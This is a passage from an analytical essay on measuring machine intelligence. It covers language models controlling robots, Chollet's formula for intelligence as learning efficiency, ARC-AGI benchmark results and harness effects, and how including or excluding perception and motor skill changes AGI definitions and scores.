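Developers can also have an unmodified language model direct a separate controller. Berman and colleagues compared several versions of this setup with direct control, in which the language model specifies each movement of a simulated arm. Under direct control, language models completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. They did far better when they supervised MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, and could accept or change its proposed movements. On tasks that MolmoAct had learned, though, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the language models overrode good proposals. On three new tasks, MolmoAct failed completely by itself, but Claude Mythos Preview completed a significant share when working with it.

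The division of labour makes sense, since the controller supplies practised movements and the language model adjusts to unfamiliar situations. *Humanoid Whole-Body Manipulation via Active Spatial Brain and Generalizable Action Cerebellum* (2026) found a similar split. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched images to grid positions with 99% accuracy, but only 65% of the waypoints it chose for a humanoid robot were appropriate.

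### New objects, homes and bodies

Robot models can now handle some unfamiliar objects and rooms. V-JEPA 2 worked in new labs, and in 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.5 model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, though it still made mistakes.

The evidence is much weaker for robot bodies that a model hasn't trained on. V-JEPA 2's robot data came from the same type of arm that it later controlled. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could transfer tasks learned on one robot to others, but its training data included all the robots involved. Berman and colleagues tested general language models on bodies they hadn't trained to control. Several models wrote programs that balanced a simulated robot dog for nearly two seconds, the full length of the test. None got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

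The middle position is therefore false of the models tested so far. On Butter-Bench, models controlled a very simple robot much worse than people did, and "any robot" includes humanoids. Berman and colleagues didn't test people, but a human operator can plainly do better than 5.5%, since people recorded the original demonstrations of those kitchen tasks by operating the arm remotely.

Whether a future model could do it is harder to say. The study combined results for all robots and control methods into a score from 0 to 1, on which Claude Opus 4 got 0.115 and Claude Mythos Preview got 0.389. Anthropic says it made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics, so the improvement seems to have come from general progress. But the best results relied on controllers that had learned from a real or simulated body, so they support a weaker claim, that the part of the system that does the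 planning needs no robot training of its own.

### Understanding, sensing, speed and hardware

A robot can fail for reasons that have little to do with understanding. One of Berman and colleagues' trials with a real robot dog shows how to distinguish such failures from failures of understanding. Claude Opus 4.6 steered the dog around an office, and the researchers drew a green cross at the centre of the dog's camera image to help Claude aim.

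1. A small trash can stood ahead. The camera showed it and the model recognised it, so sensing wasn't the problem.
2. The can appeared to the left of the cross, and the model concluded that it was out of the way.
3. The model told the dog to walk on, and the dog did so. The hardware worked.
4. The can was directly in front of the dog, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the trial.

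A faster model wouldn't have helped either, because the can wasn't moving and the model had already wrongly assessed the path as clear. It apparently treated the cross as the dog's path and didn't allow for the width of the dog's body. That is a failure of spatial understanding, although the cross may have made the error more likely.

Other parts of the study separate these causes more systematically. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time takes about 83 commands per second, but the language models could produce fewer than one per second, so the researchers paused the simulation while a model generated its next command. The success rates of 0% to 5.5% with the arm come from this paused version, so slowness can't explain them. The arm can't explain them either, because MolmoAct completed many of the same tasks with it.

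The researchers tested vision by replacing the camera images with detailed written descriptions. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, which suggests that they had trouble reading the images. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, so they were using information in the images that the descriptions left out.

Simple measuring tools helped much more. One was a pointer that a model could move around the image to find out what was at a given spot and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, it raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. A compass reading improved navigation for every model tested with it. Part of what looks like poor physical understanding is therefore a lack of exact measurements, which cheap sensors can supply.

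The researchers also tested whether models could steer the real robot dog once around a loop of office corridors, using vision alone. The task requires no dexterity, and the dog could already walk. Every model failed, whatever help the researchers gave it, mostly because it lost track of its location. Some went past an opening without detecting it, and others acted as if they had turned a corner when they hadn't. Better motors wouldn't fix this problem, which also matters for long tasks on a computer because they too require keeping track of a changing situation over many steps.

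## A formal measure of intelligence under different scopes, priors and experience

Models trained without bodies still do much worse than people on many tests of spatial reasoning and robot control. How much this should lower an overall estimate of their intelligence depends on how much weight physical tasks get and how one accounts for the enormous amount of data behind the models' successes on other tasks. Chollet's 2019 formula includes both factors. Nobody can calculate it for a real system, but it helps show which assumptions change the result and by how much.

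### The parts of the formula

Chollet defines a task as anything that presents situations and scores the responses. The situations may be chess positions or signals from a robot's sensors, and the responses may be words or motor commands, so the formula applies in the same way to digital and physical tasks.

He separates the learner from what it has learned. The learner, which he calls an intelligent system, produces a skill program, which is a frozen version of what the learner can do at one task at one moment. For example, software that trains networks to play video games is an intelligent system, and a finished network that plays one game is a skill program. In his sense, only the training software can be intelligent, however well the network plays.

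The skill threshold, θ, is the average score at which a skill program counts as having solved the task. The task's value, ω, is how much we care about solving it. Chollet considers both subjective. The curriculum, C, is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system learns from.

He defines difficulty, priors and experience using algorithmic complexity. The complexity of a string of symbols s, written H(s), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a list of a million coin tosses usually needs a program about as long as the list. H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that prints s when given r as input. Since a skill program is also a string, H can measure how much of a task's solution is missing from what a learner already has.

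Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system can't get from its training or from what it had at the start:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

Sol is the shortest program that reaches the threshold on new situations. TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the curriculum, and IS₀ is the system before training. The difficulty is 0 if TrainSol already solves the task, and close to 1 if almost nothing in TrainSol or IS₀ helps.

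Chollet gives an example with points on a line. During training, a program learns that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. To handle new situations, a program may therefore have to keep information that its training didn't require.

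Priors are the share of the solution that the initial system already supplies:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol)

If the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and a program that can draw on the initial system needs only 700 bits to produce it, P is 0.3. Irrelevant knowledge hardly affects P, so adding a cookbook to a chess program would leave its priors for chess much the same.

Experience adds up how much useful new information the system receives at each step t of its training:

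E = Σₜ [H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol)

Each term in E is what a perfect learner could have gained from that step's data if it knew only what the system knew at the time. If the system fails to absorb some information, that information counts again the next time it appears. Chollet compares a fast learner that masters a task in 10 steps with a slow one that needs 100. If both go through 100 steps, all of them count toward the slow learner's experience, but the last 90 add nothing to the fast learner's. Because the same information can count more than once, E can exceed 1, while P can't.

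The intelligence of a system over a scope is then

I = average over tasks in the scope of { ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) }

The sum covers every curriculum that brings the system up to the threshold, and p(C) is the probability of each curriculum. A system that reaches the threshold only half the time gets roughly half the credit, and one that never reaches it gets zero. Chollet also gives a version that replaces the threshold with the best skill the system can achieve. Under both versions, a system scores well if it learns difficult, valuable tasks from little information.

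### Why Chollet chooses human tasks and human priors

Chollet supports his claim that intelligence is always relative to a scope by citing the No Free Lunch theorem, under which all optimisation methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem. A method can do better on some problems only by making assumptions that suit them. People, for example, make assumptions that suit navigation. They are good at finding a short route through a few points, but they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms at finding the longest route. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness, which helps a person run, swim and climb but would not equip anyone for the surface of Venus.

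Chollet limits his own scope to tasks that matter to people because he thinks they are the only ones we can meaningfully assess at present. He accepts that very different kinds of intelligence could exist and be valuable.

He also has a practical reason for choosing human-like priors. Measuring everything a system knows at the start is generally impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. In principle, the formula could compare systems that start with very different knowledge, because it adds priors and experience together.

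He divides human priors into three kinds: reflexes that help people control their senses and bodies, ways of learning, and some innate knowledge about objects, space, number and other agents. He excludes the reflexes as "too specific to be of interest" unless someone wants to build an artificial human body. The ways of learning are part of the intelligence he wants to measure. He thinks a fair test should assume the innate knowledge in both people and machines. His preferred priors therefore include intuitive physics but not the beginnings of skilled movement.

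### A worked example

A simplified version of the formula, with invented numbers, shows how scope and experience affect a comparison. The scope contains three text tasks and one physical task, all equally valuable. The score for each task is its difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience.

A person scores 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6 on every task. A language model needs twice as much information to learn the text tasks, so it scores 0.6 / 2.0 = 0.3 on each. It can't learn the physical task, so it scores 0 there. Its average is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0) / 4 = 0.225. If we drop the physical task, its average rises to 0.3.

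If we leave most of the model's pretraining out of the count, the divisor falls from 2.0 to 0.8. The model then scores 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 on each text task and overtakes the person.

| Scope | Person | Model, with all pretraining counted | Model, with most pretraining left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three text tasks and one physical task | 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.56 |
| Three text tasks only | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

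Dropping the physical task raises the model's score by a third, while not counting pretraining multiplies it by 2.5. Dropping physical tasks would have as large an effect here only if they made up 60% of the original scope. Even then, the model's score couldn't exceed the 0.3 it gets on text. If a model learns text tasks less efficiently than people do, removing physical tasks can narrow the gap but can't close it.

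If we leave out pretraining but keep the physical task, the model scores 0.56, still just below the person. In this example, the model comes out ahead only if we both drop the physical task and ignore most of its pretraining.

Chollet's rules for a fair comparison would exclude the 0.225, because both sides must be able to reach the threshold on every task. The two sides could still be compared on the tasks they share, but Chollet also says that comparing a generally intelligent system with people makes sense only if it can learn the same range of tasks as a typical person. On that view, a model that can't learn physical tasks may be more or less intelligent than a person on text tasks, but it isn't yet a candidate for human-like general intelligence.

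### Counting pretraining as a prior

Pretraining counts as experience if we say the system begins as an untrained network. If we say it begins as the finished model facing a new task, whatever it retained from pretraining is a prior. Chollet's basic formula assumes that a system starts each task with only its built-in priors, though he says it could be extended to learners that carry knowledge from one task to the next.

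Labeling information as priors or experience can affect the score even though the formula adds the two together. E measures the information that the data made available, while P measures only what the model kept. Priors also reduce the generalization difficulty (GD), which depends on the initial system as well as the curriculum. Extra information can't make the solution take longer to describe, so GD can't exceed 1 − P, ignoring a small constant.

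In the worked example, suppose 1.2 of the model's 2.0 comes from the pretraining that we left out, and the other 0.8 comes from practice on the task. We can't simply move 1.2 into P, because P can't exceed 1. The result depends on how much of the solution pretraining left in the model:

- If it left 20%, P is 0.2 and the difficulty can stay at 0.6. The model's score on text tasks doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6.
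- If it left 70%, P is 0.7 and the difficulty is at most 0.3. The score falls to at most 0.3 / (0.7 + 0.8) = 0.2.

So relabelling pretraining raises the score of a model that learned little from it and lowers the score of one that learned a lot. This fits Chollet's intention that systems should score poorly on tasks they can already do before they start learning. We can get the 0.75 in the table only by counting the pretraining as neither priors nor experience, which the formula doesn't allow.

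### Pretraining and evolution

The best argument for leaving pretraining out is that people don't start from nothing either. Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, and we don't count that time as part of a child's learning. If pretraining does for a model what evolution did for people, a fair comparison should start counting experience after both.

Chollet's account of evolution suggests that it is very different from pretraining. He describes evolution as an extremely low-bandwidth way of passing on information. It can only record facts that affect survival and stay the same over long periods, such as that objects don't vanish. He therefore thinks people have little innate knowledge that other primates lack. Pretraining text covers tax law, chess openings and the design of IQ tests, which people have to learn during their lives. Pretraining therefore replaces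 a person's education as well as evolution, so the comparison with evolution justifies leaving out only part of pretraining.

The objection that skill can come from pretraining applies to the rest. Chollet's extreme case is a program that stores every situation it has seen and responds to a new one by reusing its response to the most similar stored situation. With unlimited training data, it could master any video game without getting any better at generalising. Modern models plainly generalise better than this program, but their scores alone don't show how much better.

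A second objection, which Hackett makes in *The biggest mistake in AI research*, is that evolution didn't prepare people for any test, whereas developers train models towards results they have chosen. He compares this to breeding animals for a particular trait, where the intelligence belongs to the breeder. The comparison fits the later stages of training, when developers reward particular answers, better than it fits pretraining. Predicting the next word of every kind of document is a very broad goal that isn't tied to any one test.

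Evolution could have supplied some of what a model learns, such as expectations about objects, but not knowledge of tax law. It would be reasonable to count only the second kind as experience, but the model learns both from the same text, and nobody knows how to separate them. Researchers can instead choose tasks on which knowledge like tax law doesn't help.

### Can anyone calculate it?

*On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024), a column for computer scientists, favours the idea of intelligence as efficient learning but finds the mathematics unconvincing. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Chollet notes that changing the language changes a complexity only up to a constant, which is usually harmless. But Gurevich points out that the constant can be enormous, and that adding it to both the numerator and denominator of a ratio can change the result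 completely. If a task's difficulty is 1/100 in one language and another adds a million to every complexity, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so a task that required almost no generalisation now seems to depend almost entirely on it. The same change would push P and E towards zero, because the constant cancels out of the difference between complexities in their numerators but stays in their denominators.

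Using one language throughout would solve this problem in principle. But Gurevich adds that algorithmic complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it for every string, or even get within a fixed distance of the right answer. He also notes that Chollet proves no theorems with his formula, and concludes that algorithmic complexity works better as inspiration than as a foundation.

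Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist whom Gurevich asked about the definition, questioned it more broadly. He asked what real phenomenon it describes, since people use "intelligence" for many things that no single model fits. Chollet says that many definitions may be valid and that his is meant to be useful. That is a fair answer to Valiant, but it means the formula can't prove that it is wrong to measure skill instead. Gurevich's criticism matters more for the worked example, because it means nobody can replace the invented numbers with measurements.

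### Expectations about objects in a test without objects

Chollet's practical substitute is a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids on average, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and gets three attempts at applying it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, so knowing the answer to one shouldn't reveal the answer to another.

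The puzzles use no language and no pictures of real things. They rely on four kinds of prior that, according to a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, people have from birth or very early life:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist when something covers them, and affect each other by contact. In one puzzle, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch.
- Some things act in pursuit of goals. In another puzzle, a line turns at obstacles on its way to a target.
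- Small quantities can be counted, compared and sorted. One puzzle requires finding the shape that appears most often.
- Space has a geometry, with lines, symmetry, rotation, and an inside and an outside. One puzzle requires completing a symmetrical pattern.

ARC therefore has a digital scope but assumes some understanding of the physical world. Its puzzles require no physical action, but someone who didn't know that a moving shape should stop when it hits another would struggle with some of them. Chollet admits that psychologists haven't settled exactly which knowledge is innate, and that his puzzles may not capture it well.

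ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The games include basic physics such as gravity, momentum and bouncing. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3* that the games are turn-based because they are meant to test reasoning more than perception or reflexes. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests and their annual competitions.

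The foundation scores each level of a game by comparing the number of actions the AI takes, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h / a)²

A player that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and caps limit the credit for beating the baseline. The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level on their first try, so it leaves out people who failed. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

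This score is the closest any version of ARC comes to measuring experience. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. But the score counts only what a player does inside the game. It leaves out the model's pretraining and a person's childhood, as the last column of the worked example does. That helps the model, and the unfamiliarity of the games is meant to limit how much.

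### Buying a score

Earlier versions of the test show how hard it is to keep tasks unfamiliar. In the 2024 competition on ARC-AGI-1, the winner scored 53.5%. The foundation then made the puzzles harder in ARC-AGI-2, and the 2025 winner, a team from NVIDIA, scored 24% with a small model. Hackett points out that these competitions ranked entries by the number of correct answers, not by how efficiently the systems learned. NVIDIA's team won largely by generating more and better practice puzzles. Hackett argues that, by Chollet's definition, its system was probably less intelligent than the 2024 winner's.

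Hackett also thinks language models undermine Chollet's requirement that developers not know the test tasks in advance, because a model trained on text about visual perception and IQ tests has some knowledge of likely puzzles even if its developers have never seen one. The foundation found more direct evidence when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model correctly matched the numbers in a grid to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The foundation concluded that the model's training data probably contained a lot of ARC material, and believes that frontier models have overfitted to the first two versions of ARC, intentionally or not.

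The foundation keeps 110 of ARC-AGI-3's 135 games private and deliberately makes them different from the public ones. Its practical test of novelty resembles Chollet's use of program length. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

Hackett doesn't think any such precautions can fully work, because developers need to know something about a test to build a system for it, and whatever they know lets them prepare. This is a serious problem, and the foundation itself accepts that training on enough similar games would raise a model's score without making it more general. Hackett would also object to ARC-AGI-3 because its players pursue goals that someone else set, while he thinks intelligence requires goals of one's own. That objection is harder to use, since a test with no right answers couldn't compare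 a model with a person.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The table gives the main results on ARC-AGI-3. The preview used different games from the final version, so its score isn't comparable with the later ones. The standard harness and the provider adapter are two ways of connecting a model to the games.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (preview) | StochasticGoose, a small network built for the contest | 12.58% |
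| March 2026 | Grok-4.20 | 0.10% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% |

StochasticGoose won the preview contest by learning which actions would change the picture and exploring as much as it could. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the ARC tests, treats its score as the best on the preview. The win shows that a system can make some progress with a good search method and little of what most people would call understanding.

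According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The provider adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. With the adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that this is effectively human parity on the benchmark.

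Memory makes a surprisingly large difference to scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter, 34 points higher than with maximum effort in the standard harness. OpenAI had noticed the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) retain the model's reasoning and condense its history. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many news reports did, because Sol's score came from the standard harness.

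Which score is fairer depends on what counts as part of the system. People taking the test remember their earlier reasoning without having to write it down, which is a reason to allow the adapter. But the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to pass with the standard harness, and only that harness tests every company's model in the same way. Even the lower score is more than 100 times the best result from six months earlier.

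The comparison also depends on which resource we count. Astra's best run cost almost $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. Chollet's formula measures only information, but he suggests that others might add computing power, energy, time or risk. People would still score much better than Astra on a measure that included money.

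### What the scores say about scope

Astra has no body, but it does at least as well as typical people on games that assume innate human expectations about objects and simple physics. This is good evidence that a system can acquire a usable form of those expectations without physical experience. It counts against the claim that general learning ability has to wait for robots, provided Astra didn't practise on very similar games.

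But the physics in these games is much simpler than in a kitchen. Every action has a predictable result, nothing moves while the player is thinking, and a few buttons control everything. ARC Prize says the benchmark has a "tightly bounded scope and format" and that the result doesn't make Astra an AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. That includes fixing a sink, which no version of ARC tests. Astra also answered questions about distance poorly in Ropedia's test, so near-perfect scores on the grid games don't guarantee good spatial judgment elsewhere.

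Researchers also disagree about whether earlier models failed ARC-AGI-3 because they couldn't reason well enough or because they couldn't make sense of the grid. The foundation says perception wasn't the limiting factor. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, although the way it received the grid allowed it to succeed. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

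*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues the opposite. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms. When the grid was given as 4,096 raw numbers, the model failed after 200 to 300 actions. With a picture of the same grid, it succeeded in 12 to 24. When it also received a description of the layout and could write its own search programs, it needed 6, compared with about 10 for people. Banwait tried each form only once, so the exact numbers mean little, but the difference between failing and succeeding is large enough to take seriously.

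Banwait's agent uses ordinary code to identify objects and their positions before passing them to a language model. It scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, compared with 1.21 for an earlier prize-winning entry. The two used different language models, so better perception may explain only part of the improvement. In Chollet's terms, Banwait raised the score partly by adding priors about objects and space. If Banwait is right about why earlier agents failed, even a test designed to leave out perception was partly measuring it, and removing physical tasks from a scope doesn't remove the need for spatial understanding.

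## Definitions of AGI scored with and without perception

A definition of AGI that leaves out physical tasks must still specify whether seeing and hearing are required. Five well-known standards differ on this. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the coffee test, which a machine passes by making a cup of coffee in a randomly chosen kitchen. Google DeepMind has published two frameworks, *Levels of AGI* by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026). The fifth standard, *A Definition of AGI* by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), includes a scoring system.

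| Standard | Physical tasks | Perception | Reason for the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Count if they have economic value, but a system needs only "most" such work | Counts only where the work needs it | Economic value is the measure |
| Coffee test | Required | Required | Intelligence should cope with unfamiliar places |
| *Levels of AGI* | Add to a system's generality but aren't required | No separate rule | Most definitions concern non-physical tasks, and robotics lags behind |
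| *A Definition of AGI* | Left out | Vision and hearing each make up 10% of the score | The aim is to measure the mind, not its "actuators or sensors" |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | Include motor control as one ability among many | Required, though perhaps not in every modality | People use these abilities to deal with a complex, changing world |

OpenAI's charter doesn't mention robots. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI didn't mean to require them, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. That is weak evidence, since a company can drop a project it still considers relevant to its goal.

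The state of robotics is also a weak reason for *Levels of AGI* to separate physical tasks from cognitive ones. If robots lag behind chatbots, it makes sense to report physical skill separately, but a machine's failure at a task doesn't make the task less relevant to intelligence. Morris and colleagues allow that a system may need a body to learn enough about the world for some cognitive tasks.

The 2026 framework, which shares three authors with *Levels of AGI*, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, lists motor control alongside computer control and tool use. It puts intuitive physics and spatial problems under problem solving, which separates carrying out an action from deciding what to do. Burnell and colleagues leave out the details of touch and smell because it is unclear how much these senses matter for intelligence. They don't say how much motor control should count, so a system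 that can't move might still score well.

Hendrycks and colleagues' reason doesn't match what they include and exclude. A woman with cataracts might score zero on vision because of a faulty sensor. Controlling a hand, which they exclude, takes a good deal of work by the brain as well as the muscles.

### How *A Definition of AGI* reaches 27% and 57%

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. They base their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and grouping those whose scores tend to rise and fall together.

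"A Definition of AGI" divides cognition into ten domains worth 10 points each, and each domain into narrower abilities. Working memory, for example, has 2 points for text, 2 for sound, 4 for vision and 2 for combining them. The paper describes tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so anyone can grade a model by hand, but two graders may disagree.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points GPT-5 missed |
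|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

The scores in both columns are now out of date. The definition's website still gives totals only for these two models, and nobody seems to have published domain scores for a newer one. The totals don't measure how close AI is to AGI today, but they can still show how much the choice of scope matters.

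### The totals without vision and hearing

Without the visual and auditory domains, 80 of the 100 points remain. GPT-4 keeps all 27 of its points, so its score rises from 27% to 33.8%. GPT-5 loses 10 of its 57 points, so its score rises only from 57% to 58.8%.

The change depends on how the dropped domains compare with the rest:

change = (T − D) × w / (1 − w)

T is the original total, D is the average score on the dropped domains, and w is their share of the weight. For GPT-5, the gain is (57 − 50) × 0.2 / 0.8, or 1.75 points. GPT-4 scored zero on both dropped domains, so it gains 6.75 points.

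Dropping perception raises GPT-5's total by only 1.75 points, mainly because the model scored about as well on perception as it did on everything else on average. Its zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience, lowered that average. This was its largest single deficit, and it lost 10 points there, as many as on vision and hearing combined. Memory storage explains only part of the small change, however. With full marks for it, GPT-5's total would have been 67%, and dropping perception would have raised that by 4.25 points.

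Most of the working memory points and several of the speed tests also require sight or hearing. The table removes these step by step, leaving every remaining point with the same weight.

| Scope | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten domains | 27.0% | 57.0% |
| Without visual and auditory processing | 33.8% | 58.8% |
| Also without working memory for anything but text | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Also without speed tests other than reading, writing and arithmetic | 41.5% | 69.2% |
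| All ten domains except long-term memory storage | 30.0% | 63.3% |

The fourth row probably removes too much, because some of the speed tests it excludes can use text. Even so, GPT-5 remains about 31 points short. Dropping memory storage alone raises its score more than dropping both perception domains.

Narrowing the scope also makes past progress look slower. Between the two models, the score rose by 30 points with perception and by 25 without it, because part of the improvement was in vision and hearing. If scores kept rising at those rates, getting from GPT-5's score to 100% would take about 1.4 times as long as the time between the two models with perception included, and 1.65 times as long without it. Two models are too few for a serious forecast, and memory storage didn't improve at all between them. But the calculation shows that a narrower scope can raise today's score without bringing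 the projected date closer.

Dropping the visual domain would remove most of the definition's tests of physical understanding, such as judging whether a video is physically plausible, rotating a shape mentally and choosing the path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase. GPT-5 scored 0 out of 2 on visual reasoning. The written questions would still test some physical knowledge, such as what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete.

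### How weights and tools change the result

Adding motor skill can change a score much more than removing perception. If motor skill became an eleventh domain of equal weight and GPT-5 scored zero on it, its total would fall from 57% to 52%. If motor skill made up half the score, the total would fall to 28.5%.

The second weighting has a precedent in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), which also starts from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory but gives half the weight to sensory and motor abilities because the body is central to human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) divides abilities in the same way. The theory doesn't determine which scheme to use. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version lists 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and control of movement,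 all of which Hendrycks and colleagues left out.

An established theory still has the advantage of fixing the ten domains in advance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this prevents a developer from getting a model to pass by choosing the domains that suit it. However, the paper says that how the domains are weighted and how the tests are adapted are separate decisions that need to be disclosed. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

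The overall score also depends on how the domain scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes averaging because it lets excellent performance in one domain hide a complete absence of ability in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is zero if any score is zero. GPT-5 would score 0% on it with or without perception, because it scores zero on memory storage.

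That zero depends partly on how the graders treat workarounds. Hendrycks and colleagues think very long prompts and search tools cover up a poor memory and fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would generally test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they agree that a model looking up historical facts online isn't showing that it remembers them. A model that kept good notes might therefore gain many points under Burnell's rule but none under Hendrycks's, without any change in its physical understanding.

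Adam Khoja helped develop the definition. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), written with Laura Hiscott, he gives a 50% chance that a model will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Both forecasts already exclude motor skill from the requirements for AGI, but they include vision and hearing.

### Using human tests on machines

As Chollet says of chess, doing well on an intelligence test can be evidence of general ability in a person but not in a machine. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, argues that doing well on IQ-test puzzles is a sign of other abilities only within one species, if at all. Language models can beat the average person on IQ tests, but this doesn't show that they would cope equally well with the situations people face every day.

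GPT-4 got full marks for writing but none for working with letters, a test that includes questions such as which letter is missing from "do_r". It would be very odd for an educated adult to write good essays and fail that question. This mismatch is possible in GPT-4 because it receives text in chunks instead of single letters. Grouping the two skills under "reading and writing" makes sense for people, but they aren't a single ability in GPT-4.

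Hendrycks and colleagues try to reduce this problem by testing many narrow abilities separately, and they recommend rewording questions in case a model has seen them in training. They also cite research finding that AI systems' abilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing used in pretraining. This correlation suggests some common factor in machines, but it could simply mean that larger models are better at most things. It doesn't show that the abilities are related to each other as they are in people.

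### Standards that most people would fail

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that many definitions require a system to do anything that any human can do, which amounts to requiring genius in every field because people's abilities vary so much. The post instead defines "strong AGI" as a system that can do everything an average person can do on a computer, and "weak AGI" as one that reasons at a human level but may lack perception or long-term memory. It considers weak AGI almost here.

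A commenter replied that a definition is bad if it *includes* most humans, since the achievements and dangers people associate with AGI require abilities that most people lack. This is a fair point about why AGI matters, but it concerns how well a system must perform, not whether the tasks are physical. A definition could require genius at computer work and no physical skill, or only ordinary skill at a physical task such as cooking.

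Hendrycks and colleagues define a score of 100% as the level of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain, not just someone with a degree. Burnell and colleagues compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and suggest that beating the median in all ten of their categories would be a sign of broad competence. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would do so (1/2¹⁰). The abilities are related, so more people would, but still far fewer than half.

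Including perception also excludes people who can't see or hear. Helen Keller would have lost all the points for visual and auditory processing, so she couldn't have scored more than 80%. The definition gives no credit for touch, through which she learned language.

### Whether human intelligence is general

Some researchers think human ability is the wrong standard. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, call human generality an illusion. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required and that we don't notice the rest because we can't do it. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary software beats him, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

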